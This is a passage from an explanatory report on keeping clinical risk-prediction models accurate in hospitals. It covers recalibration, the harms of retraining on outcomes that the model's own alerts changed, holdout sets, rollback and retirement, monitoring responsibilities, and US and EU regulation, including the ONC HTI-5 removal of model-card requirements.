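A patient with an old risk of 20% has a logit of −1.39. Adding −0.75 gives −2.14, which is a new risk of about 11%. The correction roughly halves every patient's odds, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. The value of *a* is approximate because the calculation assigns every patient the average risk. Fitting *a* to the individual predictions would usually give a slightly lower value.

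If the alert threshold stays at 10%, the correction also reduces the number of alerts, because only patients whose original predicted risk was about 19% or higher still reach it. Raising the threshold on the original scores to about 19% would have produced the same alerts. Changing the threshold is therefore enough if staff see only alerts, but a doctor who reads the predicted risk needs the corrected percentage.

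*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applied three of these updates to a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. The table shows some of the model's weights before and after each update for patients in China.

| | Original | Intercept | Intercept and slope | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
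| Age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| Open chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The slope correction multiplies every weight by about 1.34, which spreads the predicted risks further apart. Refitting changes the model much more. Open surgery multiplies the odds of a complication by 1.6 in the original model but by 0.4 in the refitted one. Surgeons in the two places may choose open surgery for different patients, or the new weight may be largely due to chance. The gain in AUROC is tiny compared with the width of the AUROC's 95% confidence interval (0.644 to 0.762), and all three updates gave adequate calibration, so there is little reason to prefer the refit.

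### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed a statistical test that weighs the accuracy of each possible update against its simplicity. In simulations, the test generally chose:

- no update when nothing had changed
- no update or a modest recalibration when the mix of patients changed
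- an intercept correction when the outcome became more or less common
- refitting when the features related to the outcome in a new way.

The updates the test selected calibrated the model at least as well as more complex updates did. On real admissions to Veterans Affairs hospitals, however, when the test had data on few recent patients, it sometimes selected simpler updates than later results justified.

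Refitting a model with too few patients can be worse than leaving it unchanged. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) tested different ways of updating a model from 2010 to 2015. The model predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Each quarter added about 456 new patients and 60 deaths. The ideal calibration slope is 1.

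| Strategy | AUROC, quarterly updates | Slope, quarterly updates | AUROC, updates every two years | Slope, updates every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.791 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| Correct the intercept | 0.605 | 0.758 | 0.605 | 0.755 |
| Correct intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| Refit | 0.570 | 0.021 | 0.601 | 0.570 |

Refitting required estimating 15 parameters from about 60 deaths. The calibration slope was 0.021, so differences in predicted risk corresponded to almost no difference in actual risk. Correcting the intercept changed only one parameter and tied for the best Brier score, at 0.113, compared with 0.118 for both quarterly refitting and never updating. Most of the drift was a fall in the death rate from 17.8% to 13.2%, the kind of change an intercept correction is meant to handle.

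Schnellinger and colleagues' comparison makes frequent updating look more practical than it is. They updated the model with the one-year outcomes of each quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's patients. In live use, those outcomes would not have been available for another year.

Two other studies also support limiting updates. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang) found intercept correction more reliable than refitting when recent outcomes were few and the error was mainly in the average risk. In simulations for *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, every updating method gave worse calibration than no updating when the event rate had not changed.

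Retraining can be worthwhile, however. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its average AUROC over six years was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months.

The hospital in the running example could estimate a new intercept fairly well from a year's cases of deterioration, with a margin of error of about 15% on the odds. Refitting 20 weights every quarter, using 50 cases each time, would repeat the mistake in the transplant example.

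### How retraining can do harm

All of these updates rely on recent outcomes, which staff change when they act on the alerts. Suppose a group of patients has a 16% risk of deteriorating under usual care, and extra care after an alert halves that risk. The alert threshold is 10%, and developers retrain the model each year on the previous year's records.

| Version | Predicted risk | Alert? | Share who deteriorate |
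|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | Yes | 8% |
| Retrained once | 8% | No | 16% |
| Retrained twice | 16% | Yes | 8% |

The first retraining removes the alerts because the extra care they prompted prevented deteriorations, which made the patients look low-risk in the training data. Patients then lose that care for a year, and once their deteriorations enter the training data, the retrained model classifies them as at risk again.

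Recalibration has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the model predicted that 10% of patients would deteriorate, and 5% did. If alerts had prevented the other cases, correcting the intercept would have been a mistake. Davis and colleagues describe a similar problem with a readmission model that Vanderbilt uses to judge its quality of care. Late in their study, there may have been fewer readmissions than the model predicted. That could mean that the model was drifting or that care was improving, and recalibrating the model would have hidden any improvement.

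Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, notes that repeated retraining settles at a fixed point, instead of swinging back and forth, if the model has only a small influence on the data. But a stable prediction can be a bad guide to treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score might settle at 30%. That score would be accurate, because the patient's risk under the milder treatment is 30%, but the patient would be undertreated.

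### The simulation by Vaid and colleagues

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this problem with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), gives the method in detail. For a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care, the team:

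1. divided the Boston records into ten equal periods and trained the model on one period
2. ran it on the next period and changed some of the deaths it had correctly predicted into survivals, as if staff had saved those patients
3. changed 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly left unflagged into deaths, as if staff had neglected them
4. retrained the model on the altered records, set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and repeated the process.

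The share of predicted deaths that staff "prevented" ranged from 5% to 75%. Even at 5%, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and reduced specificity by a relative 39%, from 0.44 to 0.27. Accuracy leveled off after two or three retrainings. In the published version, the loss of specificity after one retraining ranged from 9% to 39%.

The 39% is an extreme figure from a period in which specificity was only 0.44 even without changed outcomes. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, a loss of 20%, when staff prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when they prevented half.

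The simulated neglect may also explain part of the loss. It adds deaths among patients who look healthy, so catching 90% of deaths requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. But Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impaired the model even without neglect. They also measured accuracy against the altered outcomes, so patients whom staff had "saved" may have counted as false alarms, and some of the measured loss could come from the test rather than the model.

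One model can also spoil the data used to train another. In the New York records, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed an acute kidney injury. If clinicians had prevented half of the injuries that a kidney model correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths would have been missing from the data used to train a new mortality model. The mortality model's specificity would have been 0.54 instead of 0.63.

When the two models ran at the same time, acting on one model's prediction could make the other's out of date. If staff acted on 75% of correct predictions, the share of kidney predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 45% to 33%. The team recommends making new predictions after every change in treatment. A score recalculated every hour, like the deterioration score, comes close to meeting that recommendation.

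### Keeping usable training data

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Akhil Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking which patients were affected by predictions. Developers could use this record in two ways, but neither fully restored accuracy in the simulations. They could add a feature that marks patients whose alerts led to treatment, but the retrained models relied too heavily on it and did worse on later patients. They could also leave those patients out, but this removes many of the sickest people from the training data.

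Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. This is similar to withholding alerts to measure accuracy, but developers use these patients' records to train the next version of the model. They cannot instead use patients who had a score but received no treatment, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

The paper's example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. If developers refitted the score on these women's records, it would underestimate the risk for similar women later. Refitting it on a holdout set of women treated without the score would avoid this, but some of those women would miss out on aspirin that the score would have prompted.

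The researchers argue that a holdout set can still be the more ethical choice because it limits the harm to a small group, while a biased update affects every future patient. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the method's total cost grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. At that rate, 1,000 times as many patients would raise the total cost about 100-fold and cut the cost per patient by about nine-tenths. The total cost of a method that always leaves some bias grows in proportion to N.

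This makes holdout sets attractive for an EHR vendor or a national program. At the hospital in the running example, a 10% holdout set would contain about 20 deteriorations a year, too few to correct even the intercept precisely. The hospital would do better to pool holdout data with other hospitals, or to keep the weights unchanged and adjust only the threshold.

Scotland faced this problem with SPARRA, a national score that predicts emergency admissions. Family doctors could see version 3 scores while researchers were developing version 4, so the data for version 4 may have reflected care that version 3 had prompted, as *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains.

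### Locked models, schedules and continuous learning

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | The hospital runs exactly the version it tested | Accuracy may decline for years |
| Scheduled updates | Staff can plan the work and the checks | Updates come too late or when nothing has changed |
| Updates after an alarm | Effort goes to the models that need it | Depends on good monitoring |
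| Continuous learning | The model can follow changes quickly | Nobody has tested the version now in use for long |

US transplant centers adopted the Lung Allocation Score in 2005, and by 2015 it had been updated only twice, although patients had become older and sicker. By contrast, UK researchers update QRISK, a score for heart disease and stroke, every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. In 2020, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center described fixed updating schedules as inefficient and sometimes detrimental. They built a program that compares predictions with outcomes as they arrive and alerts staff when accuracy declines.

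In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) argue that freezing a model prevents it from learning from its users and new patients. They propose "dynamic deployment", in which training, use and monitoring happen at the same time, and evaluators judge the whole system, including its users and interface, by results such as patient outcomes. They point out that drug researchers have for more than 30 years used adaptive trials, which change how they assign patients as results come in.

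They also list obstacles. Hospitals would have to pay for the software that collects feedback. Patient outcomes are the most important feedback but also the hardest to collect. Many vendors do not let customers change a model's weights. In high-risk uses such as surgical robotics, the dangers of continual learning might outweigh the benefits.

Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, add concerns about how to validate a model that keeps changing and whether staff will accept it. As a model adapts to recent patients, it can also lose accuracy on rare diseases or small patient groups, which Guan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting.

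The case for dynamic deployment mainly concerns large language models, which can learn from a doctor's corrections to a draft. The deterioration score, however, would have to learn from outcomes that its own alerts had changed. Continuous learning would then repeat the harmful retraining described above, but faster and with less time for anyone to notice. Rosenthal and colleagues expect less benefit for tasks with a predictable structure. For most risk scores, it is safer to update after an alarm and have a person check each new version.

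### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers medical device makers a compromise between locked and changing models, called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will carry out and test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time.

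If the deterioration score were a regulated device, its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Correct the intercept once a year |
| Data | At least 150 deteriorations, including some among patients whose alerts the hospital withheld |
| Tests | AUROC of at least 0.83, and no large fall in sensitivity for any patient group |
| If a test fails | Keep the current version and investigate |
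| Outside the plan | New features, a new label or use in children |

*PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating all the original tests after any refinement, and that advice would apply here too. The new version would also need to pass the hospital's usual release gates. A plan does not cover the many risk scores that hospitals and EHR vendors run without FDA authorization, though a hospital could write one for its own use.

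*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) called an earlier FDA proposal for such updates "potentially seriously flawed", because makers could retrain on outcomes that their own products had changed. The paper contrasted the proposal with the European approach at the time, which treated each updated score as a new tool. That approach is safer but slower, and it could discourage makers from fixing a model that has drifted. A change control plan can avoid the flaw if it specifies which patients' outcomes the maker may use for retraining, as the example does.

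### Rolling back after release

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance. For the deterioration score, a moderate rise in alerts might trigger an investigation, while scores based on the wrong patients' data should trigger an immediate stop. One person on duty should be able to order the stop, because a committee may not meet for weeks.

Restoring the previous version of a model is not always safe. If a laboratory changed its units and engineers released a corrected model the same day, the old version would process every later result in the wrong units. Engineers should run the old version on current data before they switch back. If they can't do this quickly, it is better to turn the alerts off.

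A hospital may have fewer choices when the model comes from a vendor. Davis and colleagues note that licenses may forbid the hospital to recalibrate or retrain the model, and that some vendors document their training methods too poorly for anyone else to do so. The hospital can then change the threshold, if the software allows it, or pause the model and report the problem. When a model becomes less accurate for one group of patients, it is unclear when the hospital should pause it for everyone, since the other patients would lose a tool that still works for them.

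Staff need to know about each of these changes. The American College of Surgeons puts a banner on its surgical risk calculator after an update and asks users to report concerns. When an alert is paused, the ward needs both a clear message and a temporary rule, such as more frequent checks of vital signs. Otherwise, a nurse who has come to rely on the deterioration score may take the lack of alerts as a sign that every patient is stable.

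### Retiring a model

A hospital may retire a model because no update restores its accuracy, a better one has replaced it, the vendor has stopped supporting it, or staff no longer need it. For the deterioration score, the work would include:

1. finding everything that depends on the score, such as ward protocols, staffing reports and other models that use it as a feature
2. agreeing with ward staff on what will replace the alerts
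3. announcing the date, then removing the score from every screen so that nobody acts on an old value
4. stopping the data feeds and canceling the program's access to patient records
5. archiving the model, its code, thresholds, approvals and past predictions, along with the reason for retiring it.

The archive should include the dates when the alerts were on, so that the hospital can show what staff saw if a patient later disputes a decision. Developers of later models also need these dates, because outcomes from that period reflect the care that the alerts prompted. A mortality model trained on data from when the alerts were preventing deaths may underestimate risk after the hospital turns them off, so the hospital should then recheck the model's calibration.

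Researchers have published little about how hospitals update, roll back or retire models. El Arab and colleagues found only limited direct evidence on how organizations monitor, adapt and retire them, although papers on governance often mention the need for a way to decommission models.

One of the few documented retirements took place at UW Health in Wisconsin. The health system used a model to predict which days one of its hospitals would have many emergency patients, so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As the average number of patients grew, the hospital put more doctors on the regular schedule, which made the call-in shift, and therefore the model, unnecessary.

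*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* counts this as a success. It reserves "retirement" for models that worked properly until they were no longer needed, and puts models removed for errors or poor performance in a separate category. An accuracy alarm might not have flagged the emergency department model, because its predictions could have stayed accurate after managers stopped needing them. To find such models, a hospital has to ask the people who receive the scores whether they still use them.

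## Who is responsible for a model in use

Suppose the number of deterioration alerts doubles on a Saturday night. Someone has to notice, decide whether to pause the alerts, find the cause and tell the wards. In a well-organized hospital, the work might be divided like this:

| Role | Who usually holds it | On Saturday night | In an ordinary month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical owner | A senior doctor or nurse | Decides whether staff can still rely on the alerts | Reviews missed cases and complaints |
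| Technical owner | A data scientist or EHR engineer | Checks the data feeds and switches the alerts off if necessary | Runs the monitoring reports and plans updates |
| Oversight committee | Clinical, technical and quality leaders | Receives a report on Monday | Decides whether the model stays in use |
| Vendor | The EHR company or another supplier | Looks for faults in its software | Announces changes and answers questions about the model |

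If the hospital built the model, the technical owner's team also does the vendor's work. Both owners need deputies, because a model may stay in use for years after the person who understood it has left.

Even with these roles filled, each party can reasonably assume that another is monitoring the model. The vendor knows the software but may never see the hospital's outcomes. Nurses see their own patients but not the hospital-wide false alert rate, and the committee sees only what others report to it.

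### What hospitals report

In the 2024 survey that Chang and colleagues analyzed, most hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of their models on data from their own hospital or health system.

| Evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Total | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 74% | 21% |
| Performance after release | 58% | 20% | 79% | 18% |

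Only the remaining hospitals in each row, about 3% to 5%, said they had evaluated none of their models. Far more, nearly one in five, did not know whether anyone had checked the models after release, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, usually the chief information officer.

The totals for accuracy and bias barely changed from 2023, but the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

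Hospitals in the survey also reported who was accountable for evaluating models. Two-thirds (66%) named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders, 55% named a senior executive and 41% named IT staff. Hospitals could choose several answers, and 74% did. Only 3% said none of the listed groups was accountable.

### What people who work with the models describe

*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 experts, including ten clinical informaticists (specialists in the use of health data and software). Nearly all of them knew that models can become less accurate over time. But most institutions monitored their models in an ad hoc way, and the researchers found no well-established, properly funded monitoring system, even at large academic centers.

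One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier, nobody at the hospital monitored anything. The hospital's first rule was to check each model at least once a year. Another informaticist described comparing a tool's performance at some point after release with the published figures. A computer scientist had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

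The interviews also show why the work goes undone. A machine learning researcher did not think researchers should have to make sure that deployment goes well, but thought hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed by old software to do it. Another computer scientist said that IT departments do not recalibrate models because they are busy keeping existing systems running. A legal expert compared relying on doctors to catch every error to playing soccer with only a goalkeeper.

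Nurses can notice errors, but each may see only one or two. Suppose the deterioration score often misses older women with a particular condition. One nurse sees a case in March and another in August, and each treats it as a one-off unless someone collects their reports. Staff turnover makes this harder. One informaticist described training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs.

Owens and colleagues call the result a responsibility vacuum. Many professions help introduce a model, but nobody takes responsibility for maintaining it. They also argue that hospitals can benefit from not knowing about failures, since they are not always held liable for harm they did not know about. The interviews support the weaker claim that people knew the risks and still put speed first for fear of being left behind. They do not show that hospitals avoided monitoring to escape liability.

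### How both accounts can be true

The survey did not ask how often hospitals check their models. A hospital that compared each model's accuracy with the published figure only once, a year after release, could truthfully report that it had evaluated all of them, but the experts would call this ad hoc. The 79% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of hospitals that monitor continuously than to an estimate of it.

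Shared accountability is also consistent with both accounts. If a committee, a department head, an executive and the IT staff are all accountable, the hospital can report four responsible parties even if nobody reads the monthly report. Involving several parties is acceptable if one named person has the time and authority to act.

The respondents also differ. Technology executives may describe what hospital policy requires, while the experts described what they had seen. Owens and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, and all of them did some academic research, so they may be unusually critical of current practice. Twenty-one interviews can help explain how a problem arises but cannot show how common it is.

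One informaticist suggested a remedy based on hospital laboratories. Under the federal CLIA rules, a laboratory must check even FDA-approved tests locally. Inspectors visit each laboratory, and its director is responsible for its work but can delegate tasks. A hospital could appoint a similar director for predictive models without waiting for a law. Another wanted a schedule like the one in a car's service manual, with a fixed interval for each check. That would help with routine work but would not catch a laboratory change made the day after a check.

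### Independent and rural hospitals

Hospitals differ widely, which the national averages do not show. The figures below cover only hospitals that use predictive AI. They are consistent with the national figures of 71%, 57% and 58%, so they appear to show the share of these hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

| Hospitals in 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Performance after release |
|---|---|---|---|
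| In a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |

The gap between system and independent hospitals is much wider than the gap between urban and rural ones. In 2023, 66% of system hospitals and 44% of independent hospitals had tested accuracy this thoroughly, and by 2024 the gap had grown from 22 to 35 percentage points. Some of the urban-rural gap may come from system membership, since Chang and colleagues did not separate the effects of location and membership.

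A health system can pay one team of data scientists to test models for all its hospitals. But the survey accepted evaluation on the health system's data, so a small hospital could answer yes because of a test mostly on patients at the system's main site. Accuracy can vary widely between hospitals, as it did for the first Epic Sepsis Model, so such a test may not show how accurate a model is at the smaller hospital. System hospitals may therefore do less local testing than they report, and the true gap could be smaller than the table suggests.

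### When US law treats a model as a medical device

The FDA regulates some prediction software as a medical device. A company that sells a device usually needs the agency's permission, and it takes on legal duties that continue after the sale. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
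2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, for example by giving recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explains how it applies these criteria in guidance that it revised in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but companies use it to decide whether to apply.

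In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the law's use of the plural "recommendations" to mean that software should offer a list of options. Under its 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The FDA still considers time-critical software a device, because a clinician who has to act within minutes is unlikely to have time to review how the program reached its result. The 2022 guidance already gave the example of software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts staff.

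A company would probably need FDA permission to sell the hourly deterioration score, because the score triggers a page to a nurse about a possible emergency. A weekly list of patients at risk of readmission is more likely to fall outside the FDA's device rules, as long as staff can see the reasons for each score and have time to check them. The same formula could count as a medical device in one product and not in another, depending on how the company intends customers to use it.

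Bayesian Health, the company that grew out of the TREWS research, received FDA clearance for its sepsis monitor in May 2026. To get clearance, a company generally has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. This does not usually require a randomized trial, so clearance does not establish whether the alerts save lives.

FDA clearance makes it clearer who must act when something goes wrong. The manufacturer must investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The manufacturer also needs a new application for major changes to the device unless a predetermined change control plan covers them. Local monitoring is still necessary because the manufacturer may not know that a hospital has changed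 its laboratory tests.

Many decision-support tools in EHRs remain outside FDA review (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Two hospitals with similar sepsis alerts may therefore be working under different federal rules. The law is less clear about software that a hospital builds for its own patients and never sells.

### Model cards in certified software

For almost two years, another federal rule has covered many of the tools that the FDA does not review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification program for EHR software. The program is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

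ONC's HTI-1 rule added new requirements for decision support, which took effect on January 1, 2025, as a timeline from ONC (2023) shows. Certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, which the rule calls source attributes. Many people call the result a model card. This is what one might contain for the deterioration score, with invented details:

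| Type of information | Example |
|---|---|
| Developer and funding | Built and paid for by the EHR vendor |
| Intended use and patients | Adults on ordinary wards, but not maternity patients |
| Known risks and limits | Misses more cases among patients under 40 |
| Training data | 400,000 admissions to three city hospitals, 2015–2019 |
| Validation and performance | AUROC of 0.82 at two other hospitals |
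| Maintenance and monitoring | Vendor checks calibration once a year |

A rural hospital could learn from this card that the training data included no patients like its own, and ask for more evidence before paying for a silent trial.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the rule applied to any tool that learned relationships from data and used them to predict, classify or recommend, whatever its level of risk. Even a simple logistic regression qualified. Developers also had to assess and manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

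### HTI-5 and the end of the requirement

ONC is now removing both requirements through a rule called HTI-5, published in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026. The rule removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). Decision support is among the revised criteria. Developers no longer have to display source attributes, manage the risks of predictive tools as a condition of certification, or keep the information up to date, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

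The change takes effect on December 28, 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives that as the rule's general date and lists three amendments that start on January 1, 2027. In the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025), ONC reserved the January date for other changes, such as those to records sent when patients move between providers. It planned to start the decision-support change with the rule itself. Nonalgorithmic also gives December 28 as the end date for model cards.

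ONC justified this in the final rule by saying that clinicians rarely opened model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. It had made a stronger claim in the proposal, that there was no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or edited a source attribute. It also argued that the requirement was inconsistent because other technology companies in healthcare did not have to provide model cards.

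The California Department of Justice (2026) objected that hospitals need more information from vendors, not less. In an inquiry begun in 2022, it found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally could not see how vendors had built their models, and vendors often withheld important details as trade secrets. Some hospitals had removed race from their data without checking whether this reduced bias.

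California also cited a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health system group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. California argued that if clinicians found model cards hard to use, ONC should improve the cards instead of abolishing them.

Most of the public comments on model cards opposed their removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters said the cards were meant for the people who buy, approve and monitor models, not for clinicians at the bedside. This is the best reply to ONC, because a committee choosing between two sepsis models can use a list of training hospitals, even though a nurse answering an alert has no use for one.

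Neither side has shown how much the cards helped. ONC's point about clinicians is not evidence of whether committees used the cards. California's inquiry began before the cards existed, and the coalition's members had already joined a group that promotes responsible AI. Better evidence would be a count of hospitals that rejected a model, changed a threshold or limited its use because of something on its card.

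The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely, discounted at 7% a year. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show what model cards cost.

ONC did give way on other parts of the plan, keeping 20 of the 34 criteria it had proposed removing. The EHR Association (2026), which represents software vendors, welcomed several of the adjustments.

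### Contracts and voluntary guidance

Hospitals can still ask for the same information when they buy a model. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 attributes a term of the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. For the deterioration score, a hospital could also ask for:

- advance notice of each new version, with enough time to test it
- permission to recalibrate the model and change the threshold
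- access to past scores and feature values, so that staff can investigate errors
- a named contact who must respond within a fixed time when the model fails.

A large health system can probably obtain these terms. Independent hospitals have less bargaining power and fewer people who could use the information. They also evaluate their models less often. Losing a standard model card is therefore likely to hurt them most.

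Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often staff override alerts or reverse a model's output. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, such a record let people outside the program see how much depended on human review. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Some of these may not have been AI errors, because the system may have been right to send unclear cases to a person.

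The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, offers another source of standards. In September 2025 it published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance has seven parts:

1. policies and a governance structure
2. patient privacy and transparency
3. data security
4. ongoing quality monitoring
5. voluntary, anonymized reporting of safety events
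6. assessment of risks and bias
7. staff education and training.

Reporting safety events could help with the scattered errors that individual nurses notice. If ten hospitals each reported one missed case in the same type of patient, someone could see a pattern that no single hospital would find. This works only if hospitals send in reports, but they do not lose accreditation for ignoring the guidance.

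### Rules in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to predict or diagnose disease in individual patients. The regulation has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent organization, known as a notified body, must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

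A hospital can avoid the notified body if it builds a device for its own patients, but the device must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. Among other conditions, the hospital must:

- keep the device within the same legal entity
- make and use it under a suitable quality management system
- explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs well enough
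- publish a declaration about the device
- review experience from clinical use and correct any faults.

The condition about equivalent products could be hard to meet for a sepsis model, because several companies sell one. The hospital would have a strong argument if a local test showed that the commercial models perform poorly on its patients. The ban on transfers prevents a university hospital from giving its model to a smaller hospital that belongs to another legal entity.

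The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Manufacturers must manage risks, control the quality of their training data and explain the system's accuracy and limits to users. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and report serious incidents. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act places duties directly on hospitals as well as manufacturers, unlike the US rules on certified software, which applied to vendors.

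Models built under the in-house exemption may fall outside the high-risk category because no notified body assesses them. But systems for emergency patient triage are a separate high-risk category, so an in-house model used to decide which emergency patients doctors see first could still be high-risk.

The EU AI Act has required organizations to give staff suitable knowledge of AI since February 2025, but its duties for high-risk systems start later. The law as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 for uses such as emergency triage and August 2, 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. A hospital should confirm which dates are in force before signing a contract that depends on them.
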